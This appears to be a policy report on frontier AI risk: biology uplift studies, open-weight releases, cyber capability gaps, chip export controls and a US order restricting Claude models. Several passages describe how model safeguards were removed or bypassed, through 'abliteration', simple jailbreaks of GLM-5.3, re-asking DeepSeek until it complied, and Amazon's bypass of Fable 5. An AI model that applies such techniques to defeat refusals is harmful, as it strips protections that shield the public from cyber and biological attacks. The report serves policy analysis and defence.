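Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences, including the one for the core tasks, was significant. When the researchers combined the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced the chance of success or considerably increased it, but a very large effect from those models is unlikely.

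Laboratory work seems to remain difficult for novices even with written advice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI models often suggested the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger benefit on biology tasks done entirely on a computer, where AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that a novice could do the physical work.

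The trial also provides little evidence about later models. Anthropic rates its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type.

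Anthropic treated Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same ratings in September. The CB-1 rating is a precaution, since the company says it is hard to be sure whether a model has crossed that threshold.

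Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test on which experts averaged 0.221. But biology experts who worked with it gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, which meant that it saved them meaningful time. None of them rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist. It produced few original ideas and made errors that only experienced users noticed. Anthropic still restricted its dual-use biology abilities more tightly than CB-1 alone would require.

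In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a test in which teams spent up to 16 hours on a research task with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's rating but doubted that tests like this would predict a sudden jump in ability.

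Outsiders also have trouble checking these decisions. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the CB-2 rating rested mostly on exercises with human experts, whose judgements are harder to reproduce than an automated test. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* argues that a single high threshold favours the answer "not crossed", because any missing ability counts against crossing it. The essay proposes that companies commit in advance to intermediate results that would trigger stronger safeguards, so that they could tighten access in steps without having to claim that a model is either harmless or able to replace the world's best weapons experts.

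## What does releasing weights openly do to the balance?

Trusted access, safeguard classifiers and switchable modules all depend on the developer keeping the weights private. When a developer publishes them, as the Chinese companies Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek often do, anyone can copy the model and run it on machines the developer can't monitor.

### What the developer can no longer do

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, just as it cannot recall a stolen one. If testers discover a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can publish a safer version, but every old copy still works. Monitoring and access tiers also become ineffective, since an applicant who fails vetting can download the same model and run it privately.

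A model's trained refusals remain when its weights are released, but they offer little protection. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step. Users can also remove refusals through further training or by suppressing the activity inside the network that produces them, a method called "abliteration".

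With the next version, GLM-5.3, attackers hardly need to bother. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models. They published the work through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government testers have had similar experiences. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) simply asked again a few times until it complied, according to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

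*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they train a model further for a harmless purpose. Özcan and colleagues don't expect licences to help much. Meta's licence explicitly prohibited military uses, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

Hardware is still an obstacle. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte each, so most people who want a private copy have to rent servers from a company that could in principle notice what they are doing. This may change. As of August 2025, models that fit on consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

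### What everyone else gains

An open-weight model can run entirely on the user's own machines, so no data go back to the developer. Users can adapt the model to a particular task, and nobody else can change or withdraw it once they depend on it. Some safety research also requires the weights, including some of AISI's work on how models operate. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the July break-in showed the value of open weights to defenders.

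Open models are often much cheaper too. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. Lower prices would help both defenders who test a network every week and criminals who attack many networks.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) argues that the main benefit of open release is ownership. For example, a broadcaster in northern New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Neither project needs a frontier model, so a rule aimed only at the most capable releases wouldn't affect either.

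The case for opening frontier models therefore rests on users who need both high capability and independence, such as a bank or government outside the United States. The June suspension of Fable 5 gave them good reason to worry about relying on one American supplier. But open weights don't make a model fully transparent. Mozilla examined 16 notable releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can study such a model but can't easily check what its developer left out.

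Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, considers this overstated and thinks the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities" (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Papadatos points out that a ransomware group can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. This argument is stronger when the hacking skills are new, because attackers can use them at once, but Delangue's becomes stronger as defenders build the tools into their products.

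### How far behind are open models?

The best open models are roughly three months behind the best closed ones in general ability, and six to seven months behind in hacking. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the general gap by finding the first day a public closed model had matched each open model's score on a common index. Most of the cited flagship releases since 2024 came out two to six months behind. After each release, the gap grows until the next open release. The hacking figure comes from Barry's Epoch AI study, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

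| Source | Ability | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

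Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with mostly private ones, which developers can't easily train for, and finds that open models are 8 to 10 months behind on the private tests. CAISI also found a wider gap on private tests than on public ones, though the difference was smaller. GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by 12 percentage points on a public programming test and by 19 on a private one.

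The gap is also wider for organisations that can't use Chinese models. In early December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

These gaps limit how long a closed company can keep an ability scarce. If the company restricts a model for R months, and an open-weight developer needs L months to match it, the ability stays scarce for whichever period is shorter:

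months of scarcity = min(R, L)

Suppose L is 6.5 months. A six-month restriction keeps the ability scarce for six months, but a two-year restriction extends that by only two weeks. For the remaining 17.5 months, legitimate users lose access to the closed model while attackers can download an equivalent. The scarcity could end even sooner if another company offers a comparable closed model with weak safeguards.

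The formula can be misleading for models that a company withholds at first. Raschka's measure starts when a closed model becomes public, but Anthropic gave selected defenders Mythos Preview two months before it released Fable 5. Defenders' head start can therefore last longer than the published gap in general ability.

GLM-5.3 is an example of how such a head start ends. Fasano and colleagues found that the model, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits on its own. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview, though the two tests may have used different settings.

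GLM-5.3 is further behind on other measurements. On Barry's index, it scores about where the closed frontier stood in early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it was behind the leading models. Anthropic's restriction therefore seems to have kept exploit-writing at this level scarce for about five months, and the ability to run whole attacks scarce for somewhat longer.

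### Marginal risk, from the first model to the tenth

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with available tools. This concept applies the idea of uplift to release decisions, and the size of the risk depends heavily on what is already public.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 criminal groups want an AI that writes exploits. Before any open model can do this, 100 of them can produce exploits through jailbreaks, stolen accounts or their own experts. The first capable open model gives 500 more groups the ability. By the time nine such models are public, 700 groups have it, and the tenth adds perhaps five more. This is why a developer can reasonably publish the tenth model even though it would have been wrong for another developer to publish the first.

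When nine similar models are already openly available, releasing a tenth adds less risk and less benefit, because attackers and defenders can already use the other nine. But the tenth may differ from the others in ways that matter. If it is the first to run on a laptop, for example, it may reach criminals who could never afford a server.

Judging each release by its marginal risk can miss a large total increase in risk when many developers each take a small step that doesn't look dangerous by itself. If each release lets attackers do 5% more than the last, 14 releases nearly double what they can do (1.05^14 ≈ 1.98). Developers could guard against this by also comparing each model with what was available at a fixed earlier date. They should also be careful about counting closed models as available, since a closed model with strong safeguards gives an attacker much less help than an open one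 of equal capability.

Kimi K3 was a fairly small advance in open models' cyber capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best open model. Kimi K3 never took full control of a target in the test's 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. But it did complete one of ten simulated attacks on a small, weakly defended company network.

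*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article from August, takes the Kimi K3 result as a sign that alarm over open models may exceed the threat. That was a fair reading in July, but the result is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on the same test. Z.ai achieved this solely by further training GLM-5.2, which anyone had been able to download since June. Few others have the training tasks and computing power to do the same, but the marginal risk of releasing a model includes whatever capable outsiders can add to it.

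In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Mozilla's security fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A fix can become public before users receive the update, and attackers can study it to find the flaw. Specialists could already write exploits this way, so the added risk is mainly that exploits are cheaper and more people can produce them.

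Security researchers disagree about how much the existing alternatives matter. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that researchers can already find many of the bugs that advanced models find. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe looks at criminal operations as a whole, arguing that most aren't held up by any one task and that an AI agent that criminals run privately could help with many tasks at once. Saxe's approach is more useful for judging crime, because a gang with few skilled members could gain a great deal from a model that helps at every stage, even though a skilled researcher gains little from one that finds familiar bugs.

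### Options between open and closed

Özcan and colleagues at the European think tank CFG want developers to open a model only as far as they can show that doing so is safe. Government AI safety institutes would set risk thresholds and testing methods, and most models would stay open. For a model above the thresholds, the developer could let only verified researchers download the weights, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do with sensitive records. Or it could keep the weights and let researchers experiment in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the developer controls.

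**Staged release** means offering a model through a service first and publishing the weights later. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It announced it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. But those safeguards were easy to bypass or remove after the release. Two weeks is less than half the 30 days that Anthropic will give software maintainers to repair a serious flaw. A delay would help defenders more if the developer used the model to find flaws in widely used software and held back the weights until users had the fixes.

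**Testing before release** can influence the decision to publish weights only if the results arrive in time. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their joint assessment on 23 July, leaving four days to react. For GLM-5.2, CAISI published its assessment 22 days after the weights came out. For a test to change the outcome, testers need early access, and there must be prior agreement on which results would stop the release.

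**Filtered training data** and other protections inside the model are the only safeguards that can stay with the weights after release. The biology experiments suggest that filtering works best for specialist knowledge and would do much less to limit hacking skill. Özcan and colleagues also mention training methods that make safeguards harder to remove, and encryption that lets only authorised users modify a model. They consider both promising but at an early stage.

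**Vetted downloads and hosted access** keep some control but give up some of the benefits of open release. A single careless researcher can make a downloaded file permanently public. A hosted sandbox prevents this, but its users depend on the developer's servers and rules, which many people choose open models to avoid. It suits a scientist studying how a model works much better than a bank that wants a system nobody else can switch off.

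A wider objection is that restriction has already failed. A July 2026 article on Lawfare, a national security site, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments prepare for a world in which everyone can run a Mythos-level model on a desktop computer, mainly by improving the security of public and private systems. That is sound advice for abilities that are already public. Delaying the next one can still help, because a delay of several months provides some of the time needed to improve security.

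The harder problem for Özcan and colleagues is that their plan needs nearly every leading developer to take part. They acknowledge that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. They also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

### Developers and governments

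American developers are divided over open weights. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models with leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models that compete with open ones, but it has also published weights of its own, after delaying their release in 2025 over safety concerns. Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026.

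The American government has so far left open weights largely unregulated. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, calls advanced Chinese AI systems, many of them open, a serious and growing threat to national security. The government considered a ban last summer but decided against it, according to Mozilla. The White House has set up voluntary cyber-risk reviews for some closed frontier models, but these reportedly do not yet cover open ones (The Next Web). If the aim is to prevent irreversible mistakes, reviewing open models is more important, since a company can still fix or withdraw a closed model after releasing it.

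China's leading developers mostly favour open weights, but that may be starting to change. Z.ai publicly cited safety as a reason to delay releasing weights, and a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer doing so (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). China's 2023 rules apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that they deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for dangerous abilities.

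The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, completed in July 2025, advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt safety measures before release. For open models, which nobody can monitor after release, the code puts more emphasis on these measures and on warning those who build on the models. France's Mistral, which presents open weights as a route to national independence in AI, reportedly committed to the code.

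Özcan and colleagues found in a 2025 survey that Britain had no specific rules for open weights. Its AI Security Institute acknowledges the benefits of open models and does not call for a ban. The institute says defenders have only a short time to prepare before today's best hacking abilities may become available without the same safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to invest in basic security and AI-assisted defences.

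## How much do chip export controls slow hostile actors?

Nobody can take back published weights, but anyone who wants to train a better model, or run one for millions of people, still needs large numbers of advanced chips. Chips are easier for governments to control than weights, know-how or data because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest features. America's foreign direct product rule extends its controls to chips from foreign factories that rely on American technology.

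Chips are also easier to trace because they are physical goods, and especially because frontier developers need tens of thousands of them in one place, with enough electricity for a small city.

### What a shortage of chips limits

A developer needs chips to train models, serve users and run experiments. The final training run can be a small part of this. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 an hour to rent and runs at 40% of its peak speed, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. A rival with few chips may therefore manage one good training run but be unable to test as many ideas or serve as many customers.

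Chip export controls barely slow a small group that only wants to use an existing model. GLM-5.3, the strongest open model for hacking in the tests described earlier, fits in the memory of one server with eight H200 chips, and a criminal group can rent such a server by the hour.

### From the 2022 controls to the rules of late 2026

*Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how today's policy began on 7 October 2022, when the Biden administration blocked American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China.

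CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that the first version of the rules relied too much on how fast chips exchange data with each other, which manufacturers could lower or leave adjustable. The rules also underestimated how much a developer could do with many weaker chips. The government tightened them in October 2023. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* reports that a later update added 140 companies and organisations in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to the list of restricted buyers.

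In January 2025, the outgoing administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have divided the world into tiers with different licence requirements for chips. American industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind it until November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

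Meanwhile, the administration loosened one control in December 2025, when it decided to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a stronger chip than Nvidia had previously been allowed to sell them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that this helps China build better frontier models by giving it high-end chips it would not otherwise have.

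The newest rule, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. It mainly targets remote access, where a Chinese company rents American chips in another country instead of importing them. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, and to foreign subsidiaries of all these companies. Data centres already over the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

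BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit allows roughly 760 of them. Running at 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The limit therefore allows ordinary business use but rules out frontier training at today's efficiency.

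Operators must add up the computing power of data centres that are linked to work as one. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. It could use them to serve customers or run separate experiments, but a large training run needs chips that constantly exchange data.

The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to let chips reach China. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. This reduces paperwork for the buyers that the US government can supervise most easily. But a Brazilian university now has to wait for a licence that an American cloud company in the same city doesn't need.

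### How many chips get through?

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that he had never acknowledged this before. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain and maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the dissatisfied senators raised the possibility of subpoenaing members of Nvidia's board.

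Senators also questioned Huang about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing chips on. Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to downplay smuggling, so the admission removes most of the doubt about whether it happens, but we can't infer from it how much smuggling there is.

The best-known estimate, published by the Center for a New American Security in 2025, is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. A developer with 140,000 H100s in a single working cluster could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks. Smuggled chips are less useful than that because they go to many different buyers and come without the manufacturer's support. But even 10,000 chips would matter to a single company.

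We can learn more from prosecutions about how the trade works than about its size. In December 2025, the US Department of Justice announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. At $30,000 each, that is around 5,300 chips, so it would take about 26 such networks to reach the central estimate for 2024.

Renting let Chinese companies use restricted chips without smuggling them. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers. At the Senate Banking Committee's December hearing, chairman Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand,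 according to the *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

### Have the controls held Chinese developers back?

Chinese developers have said that they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2, the company wrote that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less computing power to train it. This explanation is specific and fits what researchers know about training, though a company could use the controls as an excuse for a weak product. More recently, new American limits on computing power threatened to further delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5, which was already behind schedule.

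China has tried to replace American chips with its own. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. The controls were meant to keep China's factories at 14 to 16 nanometres, which means larger features and less efficient chips. CSIS considers the phone the most dramatic sign that Washington had underestimated China's ability to work around technical limits.

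But making one advanced chip is easier than making millions. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He was defending his agency's controls, and Chinese output has had more than a year to grow since. Still, China's factories lack ASML's most advanced machines, so producing chips in large volumes is slow and expensive.

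Despite these shortages, the best Chinese open models are only about three months behind the best closed models in general ability, which leads critics to conclude that the controls have failed. The evidence suggests, however, that the controls have slowed China's leading companies without stopping them from copying most advances within months. A test score measures only one finished model, and the gap in spending on computing is far wider than the gap in scores. Chinese developers have also saved computing power through better engineering and by distilling American models, and without the controls they could have combined these savings with many more chips. Nobody can measure the delay exactly, because there is no comparable China that had free access to chips.

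### Checking where a chip is

At present, an exporter usually knows where it sent a chip but not where the chip is a year later. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some way of confirming their location. The usual proposal relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light:

1. A trusted server near the data centre sends the chip a random number.
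2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that is built into it, and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the right chip answered, and measures how long the answer took.
4. The time sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip.

Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

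If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds over ordinary fibre, it is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. Its owner could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but could not make it seem closer without extracting the key. A careful inspector would allow for connections faster than ordinary fibre, which makes the distance estimate less precise but still good enough to tell the two cities apart.

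Software may be enough to add a location check to some existing chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. A voluntary check mainly helps honest operators find missing chips, since a smuggler will not install it. If the check were compulsory, a chip's failure to report its location would be a warning sign and prompt an inspection.

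Chips at the most secure sites could not answer a remote server, because the SL5 standard keeps a developer's best models on a network with no outside connection. Those sites would need physical inspections instead. Otherwise, the direct costs are fairly low and consist mostly of trusted servers in each region, software updates and staff to investigate failures.

This method is less of a privacy concern than satellite tracking because it reveals only a chip's rough location and nothing about what the chip is calculating. Buyers may still suspect that it does more. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, partly because American politicians were calling for chips to be tracked. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, and argued that built-in ways to disable them would help hackers. A location check doesn't need the ability to disable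 a chip, and letting outside experts inspect the code would help show buyers that it has no such ability. But a foreign government that distrusts Washington may prefer another supplier anyway.

### Checking who rents it

A location check can't detect a Chinese developer renting chips that never leave Malaysia. For that, the cloud provider has to know its customer.

American export controls fit remote use of chips awkwardly, because they traditionally apply when someone ships or transfers an item, and a remote user receives only results. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, which would give BIS explicit power over remote use, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. BIS's November rule avoids this problem by controlling the supply of chips to data centres that serve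 restricted customers. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of past rental deals contestable, so data centre operators may challenge them.

Under either approach, providers have to check more than a name and a credit card. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects them to need stricter background checks, customer verification and records of individual transactions. The hardest part is finding out who ultimately owns a customer. A Chinese developer can rent through a new company in Singapore with local directors, and that company can resell to another company. Banks have had the same problem with money laundering for decades and still miss a great deal of it.

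Large training runs are harder to disguise than small payments because they occupy thousands of chips for weeks. A cloud provider can see this from power use and network traffic without reading the customer's data, so it could limit detailed checks to customers above a certain size. This would spare most start-ups and universities and protect their trade secrets better than inspecting what they run. But it would miss a developer that splits its experiments among many small accounts.

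### How better algorithms wear the controls down

Chip export controls limit how many calculations a developer can do. Better algorithms reduce the number of calculations needed for a given result, so a fixed limit becomes weaker every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on 38 tests with the computing power used to train them, and estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold per year.

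At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take this many in two years:

10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

The 760 H100s that a data centre may rent to Chinese companies without a licence would then take about three and a half months to produce a result that would take them more than ten years today. BIS would have to cut its limit to about one thirty-sixth of today's level within two years to keep the same ability out of reach.

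Ho and colleagues stress that their estimate is very uncertain. It rests on three families of models, which gave results ranging from no improvement at all to a fiftyfold gain per year. The older estimate for 2012 to 2023, a halving every 8.4 months, is about 2.7-fold per year. The size of a developer's initial shortage also affects how long a control lasts:

years of delay = log(shortage) ÷ log(yearly gain)

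| Computing power needed, relative to what the developer has | Delay at 2.7-fold per year | Delay at sixfold per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 28 months | 15 months |
| 30 times | 41 months | 23 months |
| 100 times | 56 months | 31 months |

These delays apply if the developer learns new algorithms as soon as they exist and gets no additional chips. Secrecy about algorithms would lengthen the delays, while smuggling chips, renting them or producing them domestically would shorten them. Chip controls and the protection of know-how therefore depend on each other.

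Some algorithms help only developers that already have a lot of computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes most of the gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 to changes that pay off more at larger scale. Excluding those changes, the total gain was only about 2.6-fold. If this still holds, small developers will catch up much more slowly than the table suggests.

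Anthropic's figures show that AI training has already become more efficient. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power behind Claude and that many recent gains came from better algorithms (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). For comparison, Our World in Data lists an estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

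*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for plans to prevent dangerous AI projects by monitoring large data centres, because a developer might build a dangerous model with too few chips for anyone to notice. One reply pointed out that "most" models may not include Anthropic's strongest, Mythos and Fable, which could have used more chips.

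The figures also weaken the case for chip controls less than they seem to. Anthropic found its efficient methods through research that needed a great many chips, and McCandlish stressed that computing power remains an important foundation of AI research and development, IT之家 reported. A rival could get by with far fewer chips only if it obtained the finished methods instead of having to discover them itself.

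More efficient algorithms also help the leaders. If everyone's algorithms improve sixfold, a company with ten times as many chips as its rival can still do ten times as much. Chip controls can therefore preserve a lead for as long as they keep the difference in chips large. But they can only delay a determined state from gaining a particular dangerous ability, and some abilities, such as designing a pathogen, are dangerous even in the hands of a state that gains them second.

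### Would selling more chips keep China dependent?

Some officials and chip makers argue that the United States should sell China more chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that America should sell enough for Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Developers write their programs for Nvidia's software, so switching to another company's chips takes a lot of work. Sales to China also pay for Nvidia's research and take customers away from Huawei. If China relies on American chips, Washington could threaten to cut off the supply in a crisis.

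When the Biden administration tightened chip export controls in 2023, Rhodium Group's *All In* observed that the administration was betting that time and innovation were on America's side, even as China tried to speed up its replacement of American technology.

Timing weakens the case for keeping China dependent on American chips. A chip adds to China's computing power as soon as it is installed, and it keeps working for years even if Washington later blocks sales of new ones. The threat to cut off supplies also works best when it is unexpected, and China has expected it since 2022. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying one of the chips Nvidia made for the Chinese market. China is unlikely to let itself become dependent on American chips if it is turning them away to help its own industry.

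The dependence argument is stronger for sales to the rest of the world. A Malaysian or Brazilian company that can't get a licence may buy from Huawei instead, and then American location checks and customer rules won't apply to its data centre. BIS (2026) says it wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate purposes, so slow licensing in the five newly restricted countries would work against its aim.

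How much export controls slow China depends largely on whether Chinese factories can meet the country's demand for AI chips. As long as they can't, Huawei can sell everything it makes, and each American chip sold to China adds to the country's total computing power. Once supply catches up, American chips would mostly replace Chinese ones, and the argument for selling them would be much stronger.

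## How can governments restrict a model, and what happened when one did?

Export controls suit goods that someone has to ship, but a frontier model usually stays on its developer's servers and sends only answers abroad. People in most countries could therefore use American models without anyone needing a government licence. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone that night. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, calls the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

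### A review process without a procedure

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which took a milder approach. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a review of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would use a classified test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days and to work with it to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

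The 30 days come before release to these partners. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may then have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model whose only dangerous capabilities were in biology could fall outside the review.

The order says its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing, but another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department later relied on a 2018 export law, so its letter did not contradict the order, even though developers had good reason to think the government had ruled out licensing.

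### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June, when the agencies were one week into their 60 days. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites multiple sources who said officials had made clear to Anthropic that this launch would be the first test of the new order. However, the review Anthropic was supposed to follow did not exist yet.

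Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

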